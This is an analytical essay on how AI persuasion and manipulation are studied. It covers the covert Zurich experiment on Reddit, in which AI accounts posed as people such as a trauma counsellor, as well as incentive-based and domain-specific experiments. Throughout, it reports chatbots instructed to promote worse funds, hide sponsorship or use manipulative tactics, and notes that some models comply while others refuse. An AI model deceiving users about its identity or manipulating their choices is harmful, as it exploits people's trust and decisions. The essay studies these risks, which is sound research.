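The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The Reddit experiment was one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The researchers did not follow the last part, because they posted undisclosed AI comments, which the forum bans.

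In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) wrote that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. If that is right, the committee never assessed the profiling that many people later objected to.

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, the researchers told the moderators what they had done. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also asked to debrief the forum's members. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the negative reaction (*The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen*, 2025).

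The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. But it did not object to publication. It thought the project had yielded "important insights", the risks were minimal, and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators replied that publication would encourage other researchers to do the same.

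The researchers told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish. One of them wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

The university also announced an investigation, but no findings appear to be public. Reddit said it had improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The main work since then is the 2026 analysis by Jaidka and Ahmed, which examines what the accounts wrote rather than how many people they persuaded.

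### Can valuable knowledge justify skipping consent?

The researchers argued that the knowledge was valuable, that asking for consent would have made it impossible to obtain, and that the risk to users was small. Few of their critics hold that research without consent is always wrong. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception, although consent remains central to research ethics because it expresses respect for persons.

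In a 2025 Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst set out conditions for waiving consent much like the American ones. She added that the knowledge a study is likely to produce must justify going without consent, and that participants must be able to withdraw their data afterwards.

On risk, the researchers pointed out that they had read every comment and that their accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day in a forum with about 7,000 daily posts. One could add that Reddit users already meet liars and bots. But Hurst thought the false trauma counsellor would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, since people do not ordinarily share traumatic events. Someone who tells a stranger about an assault because the stranger falsely claims to have suffered one too has lost something, even if their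 opinion does not change. Hurst also admitted that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen these personas.

Nobody measured how many people the experiment upset, or how badly. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, argued that the discussion under the moderators' announcement was evidence of harm. Part of this harm came from the disclosure rather than the persuasion, but ethics rules require disclosure, so researchers have to count it among the design's harms.

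As the researchers said, people who consent to an experiment can't be completely unaware of it, but much about it can still be concealed from them. For example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then debated a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. Velez and colleagues have since shown that participants can also agree in advance to an experiment that takes place during their ordinary activities.

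The argument also doesn't explain why the team didn't ask the moderators. Hurst compares them to the administrators of a school, whose permission a researcher needs before approaching the pupils. The moderators could have agreed without alerting any posters, so their permission would not have spoiled the measurement. They later confirmed that they would have said no. A refusal would have made the study impossible in that forum, but expecting one is a poor reason for not asking.

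Individual consent would not have resolved every concern either. Thousands of people who never interacted with the accounts may have read their comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell research lab that studies online communities, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. The groups that the accounts impersonated also had a stake, because a reader who came across the supposed Black critic of Black Lives Matter would have gained a false impression of what some Black people think.

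The moderators said that the experiment showed nothing new, which is a slight overstatement because hardly anyone had tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding is consistent with laboratory experiments. That agreement gives some reason to trust other laboratory results, but it also suggests that laboratory testing, the safer method, had already produced the right answer.

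The weaknesses of the design also matter because a study without consent needs an unusually strong scientific justification. The Zurich team based theirs on the claim that users had to be unaware, but their experiment could not test that claim because it did not include openly labelled AI replies. In the end, the team did not publish its results, and the public got only an extended abstract from a study that had put users at risk.

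### The Facebook precedent and what companies do

Critics often compared the case with Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in 2014. For one week in 2012, the company changed how much positive content some users saw in their News Feed to test whether this affected their own posts, and found a small effect. The users did not know, and many people were angry when they found out. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal". Facebook had altered which posts people saw, whereas the Zurich accounts wrote to individuals under false identities, sometimes after studying their posting history.

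Some people instead conclude from the Facebook study that technology companies experiment on their users all the time. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of researchers, says in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that companies are likely running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists face. The statement gives no examples, and evidence would be hard to find if the experiments are secret.

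If the coalition is right, a strict rule for universities leaves the public exposed to covert experiments and keeps it from learning the results. That is a serious argument for letting academics do more, but the coalition itself says there is "no question" that the Zurich experiment was unethical, and calls instead for rules that make experiments on the public transparent. It also warns that scandals harm other researchers. After earlier scandals, companies cited the danger of unethical research when they restricted scientists' access, while continuing their own experiments.

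### What the alternatives would have lost

The moderators argued that a more ethical design already existed. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were by having them write replies to existing r/ChangeMyView posts, without sending the replies to anyone on Reddit. Recruited raters judged how persuasive these replies were compared with replies by human users.

The method is in some ways better than the Zurich one for comparing AI with humans, because researchers can use the same posts for both and lose no data when a poster deletes a thread. Nobody mistakes a false story about rape for a stranger's real account. The people who wrote the original posts did not agree to this particular use of their posts, but nobody tries to influence them.

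However, the raters can only say whether a reply to someone else's opinion seems persuasive. The person who holds the opinion might dismiss it for reasons they would not think of. The test also leaves out the conversation after the first reply, and it cannot show whether users would notice a bot or whether Reddit would remove it. It could have supported the finding that AI writes better arguments than most commenters, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

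The researchers could have kept more of the original experiment by getting the community's agreement. Moderators could announce that AI will run some accounts over the next few months, without saying which ones, and let members opt out. The r/ChangeMyView moderators refused covert manipulation, but they told Retraction Watch they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Another forum might have accepted the plan.

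The announcement would make members suspicious, and the effect on the results is hard to predict. Members might award fewer deltas to everybody or accuse real people of being bots. Communities that agreed would probably also be unusually relaxed about AI, so the results might not hold for others. Reddit could avoid the suspicion by approving a study without telling users, but its permission is a weak substitute for theirs, and they would be no better informed than they were in the Zurich experiment.

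A third proposal, from Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, is to adapt the rules for medical challenge trials to research that exposes people to deception, misinformation or bots. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a disease under controlled conditions, for instance to test a vaccine. The rules require researchers to show that no alternative method would work, explain the risks to volunteers, use the lowest effective dose, monitor people during and after the study, and let them leave at any time.

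Applied to AI persuasion, this would mean exposing consenting adults to a limited amount of manipulation and checking on them afterwards. The follow-up matters because even mild exposure can have a lasting effect. Sen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people answered survey questions about conspiracy theories, and belief in the theories rose by 3% over the following weeks. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions also offered an ordinary explanation as an answer.

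The analogy is imperfect because volunteers who expect manipulation may resist it, whereas expecting a virus doesn't prevent infection. The lowest effective dose of persuasion is also much weaker than what a determined campaign would use. Like other artificial experiments, a social challenge trial would therefore be better for studying how manipulation works and what protects against it than for estimating how many unsuspecting people would fall for it.

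Challenge trials also have to protect third parties, so doctors isolate infectious volunteers to avoid spreading the disease. But anyone can read a comment on a public forum, and researchers cannot warn or debrief readers they do not know about. To meet this standard, the Zurich team would have had to run their experiment on a closed forum, such as a private copy of Reddit, where every reader had agreed to take part.

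## Can hypothetical or very small stakes stand in for real ones?

Researchers who ask for consent can use real chatbots and real arguments, but they cannot let participants lose anything that matters to them. They replace real stakes with an imagined decision, an invented product that participants believe is real, a bonus that depends on their choice, or a cheap purchase.

Experiments with hypothetical or very small stakes don't show how many people would make the same choices with their savings. Some evidence suggests that people are easier to mislead when nothing is at stake, but it comes from comparing no stakes with stakes of ten cents, and a few studies of larger stakes suggest the opposite.

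### Imagined decisions and invented products

Asking people to imagine a decision is the safest option because they can't lose money on an imaginary purchase. It also lets researchers include choices they could never offer for real, such as a probable scam.

Sabour and colleagues gave each participant three decisions, either financial (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or emotional (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work). In the emotional scenarios, the best option was to tackle the problem, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself. In each scenario, the researchers picked one harmful option as the "hidden incentive", which the two manipulative chatbots had to promote. All the chatbots, including the neutral one, ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. Participants rated the four options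 out of 10 before and after the conversation.

The latest version of the paper reports odds ratios for rating the hidden incentive above the best option, compared with the neutral chatbot. In the financial scenarios, they were 5.24 for the plain manipulative chatbot and 7.96 for the one with a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, they were 5.52 and 5.71. The tactics again did not clearly increase the effect overall, and the researchers call their findings preliminary because the scenarios were hypothetical and low-stakes. An earlier version reported percentages of harmful shifts, but it gave two different figures for the neutral chatbot in the financial scenarios, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results.

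These are large effects, but the participants were choosing for an invented user, and some manipulative tactics probably lose their force when the purchase is imaginary. Urgency is one example, since a deadline means little to someone who isn't buying anything. The chatbot with the list of tactics used urgency in only 3.0% of its financial replies.

Participants may take more care if they believe an invented product exists, as in Google DeepMind's study with invented funds, because the advice could be useful to them later. But someone who leaves before the debriefing might look for the product or act on a made-up claim about it.

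### A bonus that depends on the choice

Economists at the University of Bayreuth paid participants according to how well they chose, so their experiment did not require any such belief. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the online experiment, which had 3,700 participants. Most played investors, and the others played advisers or a bank that could profit from an investor's choice.

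Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how many to put into an index fund every time. The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index, one charging 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, the other 6 units and 3%. However the index moved, the first fund always paid more to anyone investing up to 66 units per period, and the second paid more to anyone investing 67 or more. The researchers could therefore classify every choice as right or wrong without knowing what the investor wanted or how much risk they would accept.

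The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote one of the funds, picked at random, but none on how to persuade. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how this share changed with advice.

| Who gave the advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
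| Chatbot, neutrally presented | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Participant working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their decision, though not which fund it preferred, and this knowledge made no detectable difference. Competence gave only limited protection. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48.4% did so after the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse fund.

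The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release, calls the study "fully incentivised". That is accurate, since better choices did earn more, but the amounts were tiny. They follow from the paper's payment formula. For an investor putting in *x* units per period, the difference between the funds, before any growth, is

(*x* − 2) × 0.91 − (*x* − 6) × 0.97 = 4 − 0.06*x* units per period.

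The index rose by 18% per period on average, which multiplies this difference by about 11.1 over the six periods. An investor who put in all 100 units therefore lost about 22 units on average by choosing the worse fund. At 400 units to £1, that was 5.6 pence out of roughly £2.54. The largest average loss, for someone investing the minimum of 15 units, was just under 9 pence.

The human advisers, by contrast, earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. They had at least 28 times as much at stake as the investor did. In a real bank, the customer usually has more to lose from a bad sale than the adviser has to gain.

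Such bonuses pose little risk, and they satisfy most of the economists' objections to deception as long as the researchers pay what they promised. But *Incentive-Tuning* found that researchers studying human-AI decisions mostly set bonuses by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the 97 papers it reviewed discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

### A real but trivial purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book, which they expected to own, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. All had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. They used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, and the system marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

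The table shows the five conditions. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
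| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Using a chatbot instead of search made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the rate. The rate was lower with labels, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. With concealment, the chatbot's success rate fell by about 20 percentage points, but only 14.6% of participants in that group reported any bias.

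The chatbots worked largely by making the other books less appealing. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. The chatbots lavishly praised nearly all the sponsored books, so the researchers could not tell whether praise helped. These findings are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

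After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each condition, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had convinced participants, since people who had merely given in would have been more likely to take the money. The inference is plausible but rather weak, because most participants in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost several times as much. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash. The 61.2% therefore measures how often a chatbot could redirect a choice that most participants valued at less than a dollar.

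The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained the purpose of the experiment and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. In the search condition it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. About 35% had kept their book the first time, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their mind. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the debriefing that they had not taken in while shopping.

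The purchase was safe partly because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. The system picked them at random from titles that matched the participant's request. This also means the experiment cannot show whether people would have resisted a bad product more strongly.

Even a trivial purchase can go wrong. After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the retail price in cash. The substitution did not affect participants' choices, because they had expected real books when they chose.

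### Do low stakes exaggerate the effect or hide it?

People often answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Fitzgerald (2026) cites a 1999 review in which 26 of 36 studies found that hypothetical stakes changed the typical response. When asked what they would pay for public goods such as environmental protection, people overstate the amount by 35% to 200%, depending on the meta-analysis.

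Other kinds of choice barely change when the stakes are hypothetical. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) reports no difference between real and hypothetical choices about whether to wait for a larger payment.

Fitzgerald points out that such comparisons answer the wrong question for most experiments. Suppose that 40% of people choose a bad fund with pretend money and 20% do so with real money. This alone reveals nothing about how much a manipulative chatbot would add in either case. The chatbot might add 30 points in both, so that pretend money gives the right effect despite the wrong averages. Or it might add 30 points with pretend money and 5 with real money. The relevant bias is a difference between two differences:

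bias = (chatbot − no chatbot, pretend money) − (chatbot − no chatbot, real money).

To measure how hypothetical stakes bias estimates of a chatbot's effect, researchers have to vary the stakes and the chatbot in the same experiment. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments on other topics that varied both the stakes and a treatment, and found that the bias in average behaviour sometimes had the opposite sign to the bias in the treatment effect. A study showing that people behave the same on average with pretend money as with real money therefore doesn't prove that pretend money is good enough for testing manipulation.

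*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the closest test for AI advice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

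In the experiment where 843 participants saw a reminder of these payments before every question, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 11% when nothing was at stake, and from 27% to 16% when ten cents was at stake. The damage was therefore about a third smaller with money at stake, 11 percentage points instead of 17. Participants with money at stake also asked for advice on fewer questions, 4.5 instead of 5.3. A later experiment that displayed the advice automatically found a similar reduction in the damage, but an earlier experiment that mentioned the payments only at the start found no clear reduction.

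This suggests that experiments with no stakes exaggerate how easily people follow bad advice, probably because participants lose nothing by following it. However, most of the harm remained even with money at stake, and the AI in this study gave wrong advice without being instructed to persuade anyone. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with a manipulative chatbot, and the effect of raising the stakes from nothing to ten cents is a poor guide to what happens at $20,000.

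Higher stakes can make people more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild, while the other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The second group took longer to decide but followed the AI's wrong advice more often, although Johnson had expected them to catch more of its errors. The sample is small, and because the bonus and the description changed together, the study cannot separate their effects.

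The usual worry about hypothetical stakes is that participants will pay less attention, but the effect of inattention on manipulation is hard to predict. A bored participant may accept whatever the chatbot recommends, or may skim past arguments that would have persuaded a careful reader. Hypothetical stakes also don't always make answers more erratic. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked people to divide a sum with someone else. The hypothetical divisions varied less than the real ones because more people chose an equal split.

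### What happens when the stakes are very large?

A few economists have tested very large stakes by working where their budgets go further. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*, 2021) gave students in Nairobi reasoning problems that commonly lead to mistakes, and raised the payments a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The students took 40% longer but did only slightly better, or no better. One of the four biases tested was anchoring, which a dishonest adviser could easily exploit. If more effort barely reduces ordinary biases, people with a lot to lose may still be easy to mislead when they have to rely on their own judgement.

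Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024, *How Real is Hypothetical?*) used similar payments to test a classic problem about risk. Participants chose between a certain prize and a gamble with an 89% chance of the same prize, a 10% chance of five times as much and a 1% chance of nothing. In a companion problem, they chose between an 11% chance of the prize and a 10% chance of five times as much. Under the standard economic theory of risk, anyone who prefers the certain prize should also prefer the 11% chance, but many choose the 10% chance instead. More participants departed from the theory when the prizes were large, worth up to four or five months' income. Participants' choices about imagined large prizes predicted these choices better than choices about real small prizes did.

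Asking someone to imagine investing $20,000 might therefore be more informative than giving them a real dollar. But participants in the risk problem knew all the prizes and probabilities, and nobody was trying to mislead them. People may be able to predict how much risk they would accept without being able to predict how they would respond to a skilful liar.

The Nairobi method would be hard to justify in manipulation experiments because researchers would be tricking people on low incomes out of a month's pay, even if they had only just been offered the money. Researchers could promise a large bonus and then pay everyone in full, as Johnson did, so that no one lost anything. But this would require lying about payoffs, which economists object to.

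Real stakes are easier to justify when the advice is meant to help. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank that tested whether customers benefit when a human adviser works with an AI on investment advice. Such an experiment can show how people respond to reasonable advice about their own money, but not how many would follow advice designed to make them lose money.

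A larger bonus also can't restore the ordinary defences that a controlled setting removes. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, and most experiments end before participants could ask a relative or sleep on the decision.

Real stakes also bring fear, which a manipulator can exploit. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes a 2013 experiment by Kang and Camerer in which people paid more to avoid unpleasant food when the choice was real than when it was imagined. The wish to avoid a loss could similarly make a saver more careful, or more receptive to a chatbot warning that their current fund is about to collapse. A manipulator who creates urgency can also discourage the victim from waiting or seeking a second opinion, which would otherwise protect them.

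### One dollar and $20,000

Suppose a participant has a $1 bonus to invest, and a chatbot promotes a fund that will cost 5% more in fees than the alternative. Following the advice would cost the participant 5 cents, while a bank customer with $20,000 in savings would lose $1,000 on the same advice.

At the $10.90 an hour that Salvi and colleagues paid, 5 cents is about 17 seconds' work. A participant who spends longer than that checking the fees loses more in time than they can save, so trusting the chatbot is sensible. The customer's $1,000 is about 92 hours' work, enough to justify reading the documents and probably paying for independent advice. The participant's trust is therefore poor evidence that the customer would trust the chatbot as much.

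The rates are also difficult to transfer. In the Bayreuth experiment, 36.3% of investors chose the worse fund without advice and 65.6% did so when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted it, a rise of 29 percentage points or an odds ratio of 3.3. If 10% of the bank's customers would choose the expensive fund without the chatbot, adding the same 29 points would raise the share to 39%, while applying the same odds ratio would raise it to 27%. For every 1,000 customers, about 290 more would choose the expensive fund under the first calculation and about 170 more under the second, with combined losses of $290,000 or $170,000.

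Both calculations assume the chatbot would be as persuasive with $20,000 at stake as it was with a few pence. If half the customers it persuaded later asked someone else and backed out, the losses would halve. If it frightened customers into acting at once, the losses could be higher than either estimate.

| Quantity | $1 in an experiment | $20,000 in savings | Can it be extrapolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
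| Loss from the worse fund | 5 cents | $1,000 | Yes, the fee is a fixed percentage |
| Time worth spending on checks | 17 seconds | 92 hours | Roughly, at the same hourly rate |
| Share choosing the worse fund without a chatbot | 36% (Bayreuth) | Unknown | No |
| Increase caused by the chatbot | 29 points (Bayreuth) | Unknown | No |
| Share who would get a second opinion | Not measured | Unknown | No |
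| Effect of fear and urgency | Probably small | Unknown | No |

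## What is lost when health, finance or politics is restricted?

Researchers who cap what participants can lose usually also limit what the chatbot may discuss. They may leave out a dangerous topic or study a mild version of it, such as a sleep supplement instead of a prescription medicine.

These limits matter because results on one topic don't reliably predict results on another. In a large Google DeepMind study, an AI model strongly affected people's choices between investment funds but only weakly affected their choices between dietary supplements, and the reasons are still unclear. Leaving out a rare topic can badly distort an estimate of how much harm chatbots do, even if it barely changes an estimate of how persuasive they are on average, because the omitted topics include some where bad advice does the most damage.

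### What recent studies left out or softened

Some researchers allow a topic but restrict the chatbot's tactics. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), the researchers protected participants by instructing the AI agents not to manipulate, deceive or threaten anyone. For instance, the agents could not aggressively tell people that they would deeply regret their choices, or invent a celebrity's support for a position.

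The table separates what each study left out from the milder material it used instead.

| Study | Left out | Milder version studied |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Terrorism, child safety, mental health, romance | Supplements, invented funds, single policies |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Self-harm, illegal activity, severe coercion | Everyday questions about loneliness, investing or mental health apps |
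| Sabour and colleagues | Traumatic events | A quarrel with a friend, criticism at work |
| Velez and colleagues | Polarised issues and elections | Universal basic income |
| Costello and colleagues | Committed believers and committed sceptics | People unsure about a conspiracy theory |
| Salvi and colleagues | Costly purchases and inferior products | A cheap e-book |
| *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* | Threats, deceit and harsh emotional appeals | Conversation without those tactics |

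Researchers sometimes restricted topics or participants for reasons other than safety. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, which they expected to make persuasion easier. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a theory because believers and sceptics differ in many psychological respects, which would have spoiled the comparison between arguing for it and against it. What a study omitted was therefore not necessarily too dangerous to include, and the effects there would not necessarily have been larger. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, however, says that its limits were meant to reduce risk to participants and that its data may underestimate manipulation in more consequential settings.

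When researchers exclude a topic, readers can easily see the gap. King, for example, states that Google DeepMind tests manipulation involving terrorism and child safety separately. Testing only a mild version of a topic can mislead readers more easily, because the result is reported under the name of the whole topic. Someone who reads that a chatbot had little effect in "health" may not realise that the participants were choosing between supplements and were never asked about chemotherapy or insulin.

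### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much the topic matters. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and ran three experiments in each country, on public policy, finance and health.

About a third of the participants talked to a chatbot with a position to promote and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate. The rest instead read information cards that favoured one side.

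In the policy experiments, each participant considered one policy, picked at random from three in their own country. The American policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, imposing work requirements on some recipients of Medicaid (public health insurance mainly for people on low incomes), and letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition that matched their final view and give part of a $3 bonus to a civic non-profit.

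In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to discuss their strategy with a professional adviser, and decide whether to invest a $1 bonus in it. The researchers told them this dollar might double or halve, depending on how the strategy would have performed in past markets.

In the health experiments, participants chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and rated two supplements for it. One worked faster or better, while the other had fewer or better-known side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser, and they could give up part of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial pack.

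The policies were real proposals, but the researchers invented the non-profits, the funds and the supplements. They did not invest anyone's bonus, and they told participants this in the debriefing.

If the chatbot or the cards promoted the side a participant already favoured, the belief counted as strengthened when it moved at least half the remaining distance towards full support, so someone who started at 60 out of 100 would have to reach 80. If they promoted the other side, the belief counted as flipped when it crossed the midpoint.

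The table gives each chatbot's odds ratio compared with the cards, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards. The figures come from the latest version of the paper, which also corrects a data-filtering error in an earlier analysis of individual tactics.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate? | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
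| Belief strengthened | Yes | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief strengthened | No | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Belief flipped | Yes | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Belief flipped | No | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Yes | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
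| Signed petition or asked for adviser | No | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Committed bonus money | Yes | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Committed bonus money | No | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The chatbots changed beliefs most in finance and least in health, where the chatbot without instructions to manipulate was even worse than a few cards at strengthening beliefs. An evaluator who had run only the health experiments might have concluded that the model was hardly more persuasive than the cards, and would have missed the more alarming results in finance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that none of the three domains is highly predictive of the others, and recommend testing a model in each high-risk area where people are likely to use it.

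The differences between domains are much less clear for behaviour. The chatbots' effect on bonus money was largest in finance, but the confidence intervals for the three domains overlap a good deal. On the other behavioural measure, the effect was largest in policy.

That measure is also hard to interpret in finance and health, because the researchers counted a request to see an adviser as a commitment to the chosen strategy or supplement. For a real saver, asking a professional is one of the better defences against bad advice, so a chatbot that made people keener to ask might have helped them.

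### Why was the effect smallest in health?

Each odds ratio compares a chatbot with the cards in the same domain, so a low ratio can mean a weak chatbot or persuasive cards. The underlying percentages help distinguish the two.

| Outcome | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened after cards | 17% | 47% | 58% |
| Belief strengthened after manipulative chatbot | 49% | 56% | 59% |
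| Belief flipped after cards | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| Belief flipped after manipulative chatbot | 65% | 49% | 55% |

The manipulative chatbot strengthened beliefs slightly more often in health than in finance. Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards strengthened so few beliefs, and health has the lowest because its cards strengthened beliefs almost exactly as often as the chatbot did. The chatbot also flipped more beliefs in health than in policy, although policy has the higher odds ratio.

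The cards may have been more persuasive in health because of how the researchers presented them. The finance cards summarised analysts' views and the policy cards resembled search results, but the health cards had headings such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" and were presented as reviews from a focus group. Akbulut and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the differences between domains.

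However, the high percentages in health don't prove that the cards were persuasive. People may have such weak preferences between two unfamiliar supplements that they change their ratings whatever they read. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that rated the supplements twice and read nothing in between.

The cards also don't explain the results on bonus money well. In health, only 9.7% of people who read the cards gave up any of their bonus, compared with 12.1% who donated in policy. The health figure had plenty of room to rise, but the manipulative chatbot raised it only to 11.0%.

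Another possible explanation is that the model had safeguards on health topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would have made the conversation dull. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, they rated the knowledge of the chatbot that was not instructed to manipulate at 2.78 in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health.

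But in health, the chatbot told to manipulate flipped 55% of opposing beliefs, while the other chatbot flipped 41%. If the safeguards had blocked manipulation, the manipulative chatbot should have done worse. The safeguards may have made the model cautious without stopping it from manipulating on request. The researchers could have checked this by counting manipulative tactics in the health conversations, but they counted them only in the policy conversations because they had validated their counting method only for policy.

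If safeguards explain the health result, it applies to one model at one time and is little evidence about health as a topic. Models differ a lot in what they refuse, so a dishonest operator could pick one that complies. When Costello and colleagues asked chatbots to promote conspiracy theories, the standard version of GPT-4o tried to do so in 97% of conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

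The tasks also differed in ways unrelated to health or money. Participants chose their own health concern but not their policy, and dividing up $1,000 differs from moving a slider. Akbulut and colleagues think the finance chatbot may have helped people engage with technical details that the cards left unexplained. Prior opinions could also matter, since many Americans already have a view on Medicaid, while the funds were invented. But the supplements were invented too, so prior opinions cannot explain why the finance and health results differed so much.

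The chatbot probably looked so weak at strengthening beliefs about health mainly because it was compared with the cards. That comparison doesn't explain the whole result, and the rest can't be explained from this study because each domain had only one kind of task. The results show that changing the topic and the task together can change the apparent effect severalfold, but not that people are generally harder to manipulate about their health.

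A follow-up study could distinguish between these explanations by presenting the cards in the same style everywhere, adding a group that reads nothing, and repeating the experiments with several models. If the gap between finance and health remained after all three changes, the topic would be the most likely cause.

### Do softer tactics change the result?

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The chatbot instructed to manipulate used at least one in 30.3% of its replies, and the other chatbot did so in 8.8%.

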